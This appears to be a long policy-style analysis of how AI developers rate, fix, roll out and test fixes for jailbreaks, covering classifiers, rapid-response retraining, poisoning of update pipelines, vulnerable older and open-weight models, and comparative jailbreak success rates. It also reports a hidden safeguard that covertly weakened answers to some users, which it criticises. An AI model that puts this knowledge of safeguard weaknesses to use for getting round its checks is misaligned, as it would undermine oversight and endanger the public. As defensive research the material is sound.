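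A jailbreak's cleverness can also distort its rating. *Beyond CVSS*, by the bug bounty company Intigriti, lists "outcome severity versus bypass elegance" among the challenges of scoring AI safety findings. An ingenious technique that gets a model to swear may impress an expert more than a dull one that gets it to write malware, but the malware technique is far more urgent to fix.

Questions with only two answers, like those in SSVC, should lead to fewer disagreements, but raters still need judgment to answer them. For example, CERT/CC classifies a flaw's impact as partial if it gives an attacker only a low chance of total control. Many jailbreaks work only some of the time, so raters would have to agree on what counts as a low chance.

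Developers could measure how much raters disagree before relying on the scale. They could have several experts at different companies rate the same 20 jailbreaks separately, then compare the levels they assign. The axes where ratings differ most would need clearer definitions or more worked examples like Log4Shell.

### Who should assign the level

Even a clear scale won't resolve many disagreements if people distrust whoever applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading reports about their own models, but they welcome the CJS scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks. For biology, they suggest drawing on the existing BioTIER standard. The CJS draft partly provides the public grading rules they want, but a finder who disagrees with Anthropic's rating still has no independent expert to appeal to.

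Handing the scale to the Frontier Model Forum would help companies use the same definitions, but it wouldn't solve the problem of self-grading. The Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit", and its members make the models the scale would rate.

Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to merge with an existing effort at a body with wider membership. It favours the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks. That system covers AI flaws in general and already incorporates some of SSVC's method. The article's author is one of the system's founding members and admits to being biased. The founders also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but others come from US government agencies, a bank and a university, so the AI developers would at least have to persuade other people.

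CNAS wants the US government to do the rating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. This would catch jailbreaks that each company dismisses because they also work on its competitors' models. But the government isn't a neutral rater either. It cut off access to Fable 5 while the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute, and officials who have taken a step like that may not want to conclude that the jailbreak was minor.

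The developer can assign a provisional level on the day a report arrives and start work while an independent reviewer checks the level. If the reviewer raises a CJS-2 to a CJS-3, the developer can add people to a fix already under way. The most harmful mistake would be to rate a dangerous jailbreak CJS-0, because nobody would have started on a fix, so the reviewer should check CJS-0 ratings first.

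## Building a fix and how fast each kind can be built

Once a developer has decided which jailbreak to fix first, it has to choose a kind of fix. Quick fixes are mostly crude and thorough ones can take months, so developers often deploy a quick one and replace it later.

Anthropic said in its May 2025 safeguards report that it could often resolve a problem in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. A more sophisticated attack might expose a fundamental weakness and require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months. The choice of fix also depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, how much work each option takes and how much that option would bother legitimate users.

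### Banning accounts and filtering known text

A developer that catches someone using a jailbreak can end the session or close the account without changing any model or classifier. This stops that person, but the jailbreak keeps working for everyone else. Bans therefore help most against jailbreaks that only a few people know, which are also the ones monitoring is most likely to miss.

A banned user can try to open another account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) suggests identity checks strict enough to make this difficult for customers who get a model with fewer safeguards. Extending the checks to everyone would make bans more effective, but people would have to prove their identity even for ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe. A mistaken ban is also worse than a mistaken refusal because the user loses the whole service. Human reviewers can prevent some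 of these mistakes, since they may judge ambiguous cases better than automated tools do, but they are slow and have to read private conversations.

Another quick fix is to block known text. If a jailbreak prompt is circulating on a forum, engineers can write a filter that refuses any request containing its wording. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such filters run fast and give consistent results, but they can miss anything that depends on context. OpenAI seems to have blocked the old "Do Anything Now" prompts this way in 2023, and small changes in wording weakened the block.

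A text filter affects few legitimate users, mainly people who quote the jailbreak prompt to study it. It stops only attackers who copy and paste the prompt, though that may be most of them in the first days after a jailbreak goes public.

### Adjusting a classifier without retraining it

A classifier typically gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks anything above a threshold. Engineers can lower the threshold without retraining the classifier, which will then block jailbreaks that scored just below the old threshold.

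Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold doesn't help against a jailbreak that the classifier scores as no more suspicious than a question about gardening, because catching it would mean blocking the gardening question too. On a busy service, even a small change to the threshold can mean thousands more refusals a day. That might be acceptable for two days while engineers build something better, but less so for two months.

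Some developers use an ordinary language model as a classifier by giving it written instructions about what to flag. Engineers can respond to a new jailbreak by adding a description of it to the instructions. The Frontier Model Forum considers these classifiers simple to set up and customise, but every check uses computing power and makes the user wait. A smaller model uses less computing power but may make the checks less accurate.

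### Retraining a classifier from one example

A developer can retrain a classifier to recognise a new jailbreak, but may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough. They measured how well a defence adapted after seeing a few jailbreaks, rather than whether it could resist all of them, because defences that stayed unchanged after launch had a poor record. People had publicly broken some of those within hours of release.

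The RapidResponseBench benchmark uses six families of attack from earlier research published in 2023 and 2024: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, Many-shot Jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each family has an ordinary version and an altered version, which imitates an attacker adapting an old method to get past a new defence. The defence sees a few successful attacks of the ordinary kind and is then tested on new attacks of that kind and on the altered ones. The harmful requests come from a public list, with a different hundred for each set, so a defence can't succeed just by memorising the topics.

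The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model was protected by a guard, Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta released to check requests before they reach the model.

Peng and colleagues used a step they call jailbreak proliferation to get enough training data from so few attacks. They gave a language model one observed jailbreak and had it summarise the strategy, then write an imitation aimed at a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each family. All five defences they compared used these imitations together with harmless requests.

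| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guard on the observed attacks, the imitations and harmless requests | Best on both ordinary and altered attacks, with the smallest effect on refusals |
| Regex | A language model writes text-matching patterns and refines them until they catch the known attacks and few harmless requests | Cut the success of ordinary attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but did noticeably worse on altered ones |
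| Embedding | Turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its content, and trains a simple classifier on the lists | Also did noticeably worse on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five known attacks or imitations most similar to the new request | Lost less of its effect on altered attacks |
| Defense prompt | Adds text to every request that is meant to neutralise known attacks | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on ordinary ones |

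Given one example from each family, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of ordinary attacks more than 240-fold and of altered attacks more than 15-fold, on average across the three models. About four of every 1,000 ordinary attacks that worked before would still get through, as would about 64 of every 1,000 altered ones.

Most methods improved with more real examples, but guard fine-tuning had little left to gain on ordinary attacks after the first example. With no imitations, ordinary and altered attacks succeeded against guard fine-tuning 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 imitation attempts per family, that rate fell to about 1.3%. The same increase roughly halved the rates for the regex and embedding methods. The defense prompt beat both guard fine-tuning and regex when there were no imitations, but barely improved as more were added.

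Which model wrote the imitations mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. With guard fine-tuning, going from the weakest to the strongest reduced the remaining attack success rate by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady. The other methods hardly benefited. A developer that wants a better fix quickly should therefore generate more imitations before it looks for a better model to write them. It also doesn't need to wait for more reports, provided the first one includes the actual prompt.

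### What the benchmark leaves out

All five methods made the system refuse more requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning had the smallest effect, but the test favored it. The researchers set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level. They also note that Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen WildChat, so it may have improved partly by learning what that collection's harmless requests look like. And filters had already removed inappropriate content from the requests, probably including many of the borderline ones that a guard is most likely to block by mistake.

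The researchers created the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the retrained guard. A real attacker whose jailbreak stops working can try another version a minute later. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the response works might design attacks around it, and leave this for later research.

The benchmark also starts after a jailbreak has been noticed. It assumes that a slower check has recognised the harmful answer and supplied the jailbreak as an example. Rapid response needs that example, so it can shorten only the part of the exposure window that follows detection.

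### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic tried the same approach on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier version of its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated imitations of the prompts in the first half and trained on them. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that the success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is better evidence than the benchmark in some ways, because people wrote the attacks and the classifier had to handle later attacks using only earlier ones. But some people may have written attacks in both halves, which would make the later ones easier to recognise. The attackers were also targeting the old classifier, so this test doesn't show how they would have adapted to the new one.

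Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Together they took at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, a small part of the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic gave for a rapid response. Anthropic says putting the new classifier into production can add days. The rest of the time probably goes on understanding the report, collecting examples and deciding what to block, and faster training wouldn't shorten any of that.

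The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. Its false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These harmless questions are close to the harmful requests, unlike most of those in WildChat. Anthropic thinks it could reduce these errors by generating more harmless examples of advanced biology. It could do this before deploying the fix, which would add to the time needed, or afterwards.

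Fixing one jailbreak may also help against others. Anthropic expected its classifiers to become more robust over time, because training against one category of jailbreak had sometimes protected them from entirely different ones. If so, the first few fixes to a new classifier should be the most valuable. But the company expected some attacks to get round this kind of defence completely.

### When the classifier needs a new design

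*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a weakness that more training examples would not have fixed. In the previous design, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer without access to the request. Testers found that some harmful answers look innocent on their own, so the second classifier could not be trained to recognise them reliably.

Anthropic's researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing power, so they had to redesign the system again to reduce this. The final version screens all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide what to block.

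| System in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, with previous design at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

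A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final version has the lowest rate, but the numbers are small. At the previous design's rate, testers would have found about four such jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none roughly one time in nine. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

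The paper compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the classifiers Anthropic described in 2025. But the previous design, as the researchers rebuilt it for this study, already refused only 0.073%, so the new design's improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. Its clearest gain is that it needs little extra computing, about 1% by Anthropic's figure, which makes it easier to protect every model a company serves.

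In a two-stage system, a probe passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. As an emergency measure, engineers can also set the probe to pass on more conversations. This uses some extra computing power, but the probe doesn't refuse anyone itself. The measure works only if the stronger classifier can detect the jailbreak.

Probes are usually quick to retrain, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but each new version of a model generally needs its own probe. A company with five versions in service might have to retrain five probes to fix one jailbreak. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* needed about a quarter of the training data, and it made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

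### Retraining the model or waiting for the next one

All the fixes so far leave the model as likely to answer as before, so it will still respond if a variant gets past the classifier. The Fable 5 classifier from June 2026 is one example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains that the model can still identify the vulnerabilities in the outside report, but that the classifier catches the request and sends it to an older model.

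To change the model's own behaviour, developers collect jailbreaks from testers and real use, pair them with refusals and train the model on the pairs. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a baseline defence that can turn into a cat-and-mouse game and may fail against new attacks. The training can also make the model so cautious that it declines legitimate questions, such as medical ones. Because it changes the model that everyone uses, engineers would have to check that the model hasn't become worse at unrelated work. This fix is therefore probably slower than retraining a classifier, which they can test mainly on what it blocks.

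Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular subjects, but a small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back, and a model may reconstruct it from related facts. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but for an existing model that would mean retraining from scratch.

Sometimes a developer wouldn't want to remove the ability even if it could. Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both attacking it and repairing it. During the dispute over Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an argument on his blog that nobody could remove the ability in question without making the model worse at fixing bugs (Willison, 2026). Similarly, in biology, the knowledge that helps one person develop a vaccine may help another modify a pathogen.

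The last option is to leave the jailbreak unfixed until the next model. This takes no extra work now and causes no new false positives, but the jailbreak keeps working until the new model is out and the old one is retired. It is a reasonable choice for a jailbreak that only produces swearing. The developer still has to include the jailbreak in the new model's training and tests, because the new model can have the same weakness.

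### Bad data in the update process

Rapid response trains a classifier on text from attackers, which is risky if nobody checks the text first. *Rapid Poison* (2026) showed that attackers can feed bad data into this kind of automatic update process, so that the new classifier blocks harmless requests or lets jailbreaks through.

Staff could review the new training data and test every updated classifier on a fixed set of prompts that no outsider can influence. A general test might still miss a fault that affects only a narrow range of requests. Reviewing thousands of generated examples by hand would take up much of the time that automation saves, so a developer might review only the original reports and a sample of the generated examples. The same risk applies to a detector that retrains weekly on its own predictions, as Piet and colleagues' did.

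### Speed and false positives

A quick fix tends to block too much, because engineers need time to find out which harmless requests resemble the jailbreak. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The model gave weaker help to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

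Anthropic explained, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. The restriction wasn't a response to a jailbreak, but the same reasoning would apply to one. An attacker who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request, but may not notice if the answer is subtly worse instead. An honest user won't notice either, and may rely on the bad answer. Anthropic now calls the hidden version the wrong tradeoff, and it seems right to accept a slower or cruder fix to avoid deceiving customers.

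A developer can also make each false positive less disruptive. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Someone with a harmless question still gets an answer, so Anthropic can block more widely while it works on a precise fix.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with cautious biology safeguards and loosened them about two months later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August update reduced the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Users should see the difference when they ask about symptoms or lab results, for instance. Blocking widely first and fixing the false positives later is the right order for a dangerous jailbreak, because it ends the exposure before developers spend time on reducing the inconvenience to users. But developers have less reason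 to hurry with the second step, because false positives, such as a biology student getting a weaker answer, attract little press coverage.

An average refusal rate can also hide which users a fix affects most. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse one request in 2,000 across all traffic, which most users would never notice. Yet the retrained classifier in its 2025 test blocked more than a fifth of GPQA's harmless biology questions. The two figures come from different systems, but a novelist could easily fail to notice a classifier that often blocks a virologist's harmless questions. Before deploying a quick fix, a developer should measure refusals among the people who work closest to the forbidden subject.

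### Whether a fix needs long-term work

Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work conflicts with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) described this work as "long-term, model-wide safety training". They wrote that reports made through Google's products record details its safety teams need for this training, such as the model version.

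The two sides are partly talking about different fixes. Google describes changing the model to stop it giving the harmful answer, which is slow work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe stopping a known type of attack, and experiments by Peng and colleagues and by Anthropic support their position on that kind of fix.

Google's position is stronger for insults, sexual material and bias than for weapons. Anthropic's test covered weapons, a subject most users never come near. In the other categories, people disagree about what is harmful, and millions of ordinary conversations come close to what is forbidden, so a hastily trained classifier would probably make many more mistakes. That is a good reason to take longer to fix a jailbreak that produces offensive jokes, but not a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

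FAR.AI's experience partly supports each side. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a post from Gleave's own organisation, reports that FAR.AI's work led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved the safety of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So Google can act on outside findings, though the post doesn't mention how long it took. It also acknowledges that many of the problems FAR.AI finds still have no technical solution.

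Google may already have what it needs to respond faster. A rapid response can start from a single working jailbreak, and a user's feedback contains the prompt if it includes the conversation. Google would still have to find that report among all the complaints about rude or unhelpful answers.

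## Getting the fix onto every model and checking that it holds

A developer can fix a jailbreak on its main model and leave it working in several other places.

| Where the jailbreak can survive | Why the fix may miss it | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Older versions still on sale | Engineers built or tested the fix only for the newest model | The developer |
| Smaller, cheaper models | They often have lighter classifiers | The developer |
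| Copies on other companies' clouds | The partner may run the service and set its own dates | The developer and the partner |
| Customised copies | Further training can weaken a model's refusals | The developer and the customer |
| Rival developers' models | The rival never heard of the jailbreak, or didn't act | Each rival |
| Downloaded open-weight models | The copies run on strangers' computers | Nobody |

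### Older and smaller models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 18 Claude models that customers could still use in early December 2026, 16 of them active and two awaiting retirement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so that customers have time to test their products on a replacement. Retiring a vulnerable version is therefore a slow way to end a jailbreak.

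A classifier that reads only text could in principle protect all 18, but the developer has to turn it on for each one and may choose not to. The Decoder reported that Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, launched under ASL-2, a lighter set of protections than the ASL-3 safeguards on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic judged that Haiku posed little risk of helping with weapons. That is a sensible reason to use fewer classifiers, since a jailbreak can't get expert help from a model that is unable to provide it. But small models improve too, so the developer has to reassess the risk with each release.

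The misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, perhaps because attackers preferred models with weaker safeguards. But the cases cover nine months, and Fable 5 was available for only about two of those months.

### Copies on other companies' clouds

Many businesses reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic operates some of these services itself, but Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers, sets its own dates for retiring models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists some retirement dates that are more than a year later than Anthropic's.

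| Model | Anthropic's retirement date | Latest date announced for Bedrock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 494 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 | 381 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 267 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 221 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 156 days |

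The late dates often apply to only a few regions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, stayed longest in Mumbai and London. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives a third date for that model, 11 May 2026. Resellers can also drop a model early. The German IT company T-Systems planned to stop serving Fable 5 on 30 November 2026, according to its *Scheduled for Retirement*, although Anthropic will keep the model until at least June 2027.

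A partner can add safeguards to an old model, so a late retirement date doesn't prove that a jailbreak survived. Claude 3 Sonnet is also so weak by current standards that an attacker would gain little by jailbreaking it. Opus 4.1 is more concerning because Anthropic considered it capable enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires those safeguards to meet the same criteria when a partner hosts the model. Anthropic has documented how it meets this requirement but keeps the document confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a new classifier reaches every cloud on the same day.

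Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with its new classifier, first on Anthropic's own products. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Cloud customers had to wait longer, but the delay exposed nobody because the model was off. Normally a developer updates a running service, and any copy that gets the update late stays vulnerable until then.

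### Customised copies

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), which can undo its refusal training. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) showed this on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite the restrictions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google placed on the training data. These were the strongest models that each company then let customers fine-tune.

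A customised copy also keeps the parameters it started from. If the developer later retrains the original model to refuse a jailbreak, existing copies don't change. A classifier outside the model works better for these copies if their traffic passes through it. Existing custom deployments on Bedrock can keep running after Amazon closes the underlying model to new customers, so some copies remain in use after the developer has probably stopped improving the original.

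### Gaps the developer doesn't know about

A company can wrongly believe it has protected every model. The Next Web reports that a setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers for contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access in that time. Staff later found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and it now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind.

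Any new classifier Anthropic deployed in those months would have missed the same traffic. The simplest check is to send a known forbidden request through every route to a model, including internal ones, and confirm that something blocks it. Anthropic tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across its products, but such a test covers only the routes someone has listed.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

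A fix at one company doesn't protect other companies' models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model if it is very effective on the first and if the two models represent text in similar ways. A developer should therefore expect its strongest jailbreaks to work on its other models, and quite possibly on its competitors' models.

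Barton-Cooper, for example, found a universal jailbreak in September 2025. Within about three days he had confirmed that it worked, without adjustment, on three of the four leading models he tried. He began reporting it that month to the developers that had a way to receive reports. In 2026 he ran it on 23 models from seven developers.

Barton-Cooper used 179 forbidden prompts from *ClearHarm*, a test set from FAR.AI. The set leaves out topics on which companies reasonably differ, such as medical advice and extreme political opinions, which makes comparisons between developers fairer. He sent each prompt with and without the jailbreak. Where possible, he also tested each model with and without reasoning, the step-by-step working a model does before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, and only a perfect score for detail and helpfulness counted as a success.

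| Model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber prompts only | 26 of 29 | 19 of 29 |

With reasoning off, 17 of 21 models gave at least one complete harmful answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained vulnerable in every category, though much more so on cyberattacks than on weapons. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did better but still failed sometimes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave no complete harmful answers, while its older Llama 4 Maverick failed almost every time.

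Amazon scheduled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which predates Anthropic's weapons classifiers, to run for 267 days after Anthropic retired it. Haiku 4.5 resisted the jailbreak with apparently less protection than the larger models. Something outside the model blocked about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet but none of those to Haiku, so Haiku's resistance probably came from its own training. If someone finds a way past that training, there may be little else to stop them.

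xAI's Grok models had been among the easiest to jailbreak between September and November 2025. They were much more resistant in the later tests, and xAI seems to have added safeguards to older versions as well as new ones. Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply to his report. The company may have acted on it anyway, or on somebody else's, or it may have been improving its safeguards for unrelated reasons.

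We can't work out any company's repair time from these results. Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 all came out after the discovery, so they may never have been vulnerable. Each figure comes from one run with an automated judge, and a dangerous answer with a detail missing counted as a failed jailbreak. Barton-Cooper used the same jailbreak text throughout. A model that has learned to recognise that text would score 0% even if a reworded version still worked.

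### Attackers can choose the weakest model

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000.

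The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools but little skill, and they exclude attacks that FAR.AI deliberately held back. The ranking seems more reliable than the amounts, because all four models faced the same attacks. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence.

Someone who wants help with a weapon and is refused by Fable 5 can try Grok next. So when one company fixes a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, the public is safer only to the extent that the fixed model was more capable than the ones still vulnerable. In 2026 the leading models are close enough in ability that the gain in safety may be small.

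### Open weights

Developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. They can publish a better version, but existing copies keep their weaknesses, and owners who want those weaknesses have no reason to switch. For these copies the exposure window never closes, although the jailbreak matters less once much stronger models are freely available.

Open-weight models also tend to start out less resistant to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

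DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, has a poor record with jailbreaks that are already public. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged. It had a 100% success rate and took about 15 minutes of effort.

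Struppek and his colleagues point out that developers can't patch open weights after release. That is true of downloaded copies, but this test used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have put a classifier in front of the model. It could also have trained V4-Pro against the old jailbreak before publishing the weights, which was its only chance to protect downloaded copies.

Other companies that host an open-weight model can protect their own customers' traffic in the same way. Amazon plans to keep DeepSeek R1 on Bedrock in three US regions until 30 March 2027, more than two years after the model failed all 50 prompts. Amazon could quickly block those prompts on its servers, but the block wouldn't affect people who run R1 on their own computers.

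New open-weight models can still improve on old ones. With reasoning on, Kimi K3 completely resisted Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, which had worked on K2.5 about a quarter of the time. With reasoning off, K3 still failed on about one prompt in five, and anyone running a downloaded copy can turn reasoning off.

### Old jailbreaks and new Claude models

The bug bounty 0DIN tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because Anthropic suspended the model three days after launch, so the true number is probably higher than 11.

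The drop is large enough that Anthropic has very likely become better at blocking known methods. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how harmful the 11 successful jailbreaks were, so they could include several serious ones or none. Part of the improvement may come from Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin. The article also advertises a scanner that 0DIN sells for this kind of test, so 0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject.

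Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both still active in December 2026, and Anthropic won't retire either before April 2027. Unless Anthropic has added protections to them since 0DIN's tests, dozens of known jailbreaks that fail on Fable 5 still work on an older model that users can select from the menu. Passing Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8 is safe only if Opus 4.8 is too weak to give dangerous help or has adequate safeguards.

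### How to test a fix

The developer should first rerun the original jailbreak on every affected model and through every route customers use. It should repeat each prompt many times, because a model can refuse once and comply on the next try. It also helps to run the same prompts against the old safeguards. If the jailbreak no longer works there either, the testers have copied it wrongly or something else has changed, so its failure against the new safeguards isn't evidence that the fix works.

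The next test uses variants of the jailbreak. These have to differ from the ones engineers used to train the fix, or the test will mainly measure memorization. Before its May 2025 launch, Anthropic applied a variety of known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test cases. It removed methods that garbled a question too badly for even an unprotected model to answer, since blocking those would have inflated the score. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the rest. But all the cases came from the same 25 questions, so the test covered methods much better than subjects.

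Automated judges make mistakes when deciding which answers are harmful. Franco (2026) attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and had three models review every apparent success. An attack counted only if at least two of them agreed, because a single judge tends to report too many successes. That rule is good for estimating how often attacks work. When checking a fix, though, missing a real success is worse than investigating a false one, so a person should read any answer that even one judge flags.

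The developer also needs to know what else the fix blocks. For a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic's list of harmless uses would make a reasonable test set. It includes debugging, log analysis, patch management, reverse-engineering malware, and questions about historical vulnerabilities. Running the same harmless requests through the old and new classifiers would show how many refusals the fix added and which users got them.

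Outsiders should then try to break the fix. Anthropic says that after the June 2026 report on Fable 5, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company has promised to share future fixes with the government for independent testing. Outside testers can also find problems that a patch won't solve. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The person who reported the jailbreak would also be a good tester, because they know which variation they would have tried next.

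### What a clean test proves

If testers try 300 variants and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300), and a higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

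At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 500 independent attempts is still over 99% likely to succeed at least once. Larger tests can rule out smaller rates:

| Variants tested, none successful | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 500 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The last column gives the worst case, and the true rate may be far lower than the test can show. By the same calculation, Barton-Cooper's result of 0 out of 179 on newer Claude models is consistent with that jailbreak succeeding on up to 1.7% of similar questions.

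This arithmetic assumes that the variants are independent and resemble what attackers will try. If one language model writes all 300, many will be near-copies of each other, and the test may be equivalent to one with only 30 or 40 independent variants. Attackers also adjust their prompts after each refusal, and a fixed list doesn't test for that. Even 30,000 generated prompts could miss a variant that one persistent person finds in an afternoon, so large automated tests and human testers are both necessary.

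If account controls stop someone after 20 blocked requests, though, a 1% success rate per request gives them only about an 18% chance of getting through even once. One success is also not a universal jailbreak, because someone who needs dozens of detailed answers has to get through repeatedly unless the variant that worked once keeps working.

### Keeping the jailbreak as a permanent test

A fix can stop working when engineers retrain the classifier, loosen it to reduce false positives or launch a new model. Software companies guard against similar failures with regression tests, which they run before every release to check that old bugs haven't returned. An AI developer can save each fixed jailbreak and its variants to use as regression tests.

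Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with attacks that had drawn fairly detailed harmful answers in an earlier bug bounty. Its previous classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the new ones it was about to release blocked 98.3%. The remaining 1.7% would still have worked, although Anthropic had time to examine each attack before launch.

The collection needs regular additions, and *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) proposes a way to automate them. The method runs existing attacks against a few development models to produce a large pool of prompts, then selects the most effective ones as the test set. The developer can repeat the process when new attack methods appear. It should also withhold some prompts from the people who train the classifiers, because a classifier trained on the whole test will pass it without necessarily being any safer.

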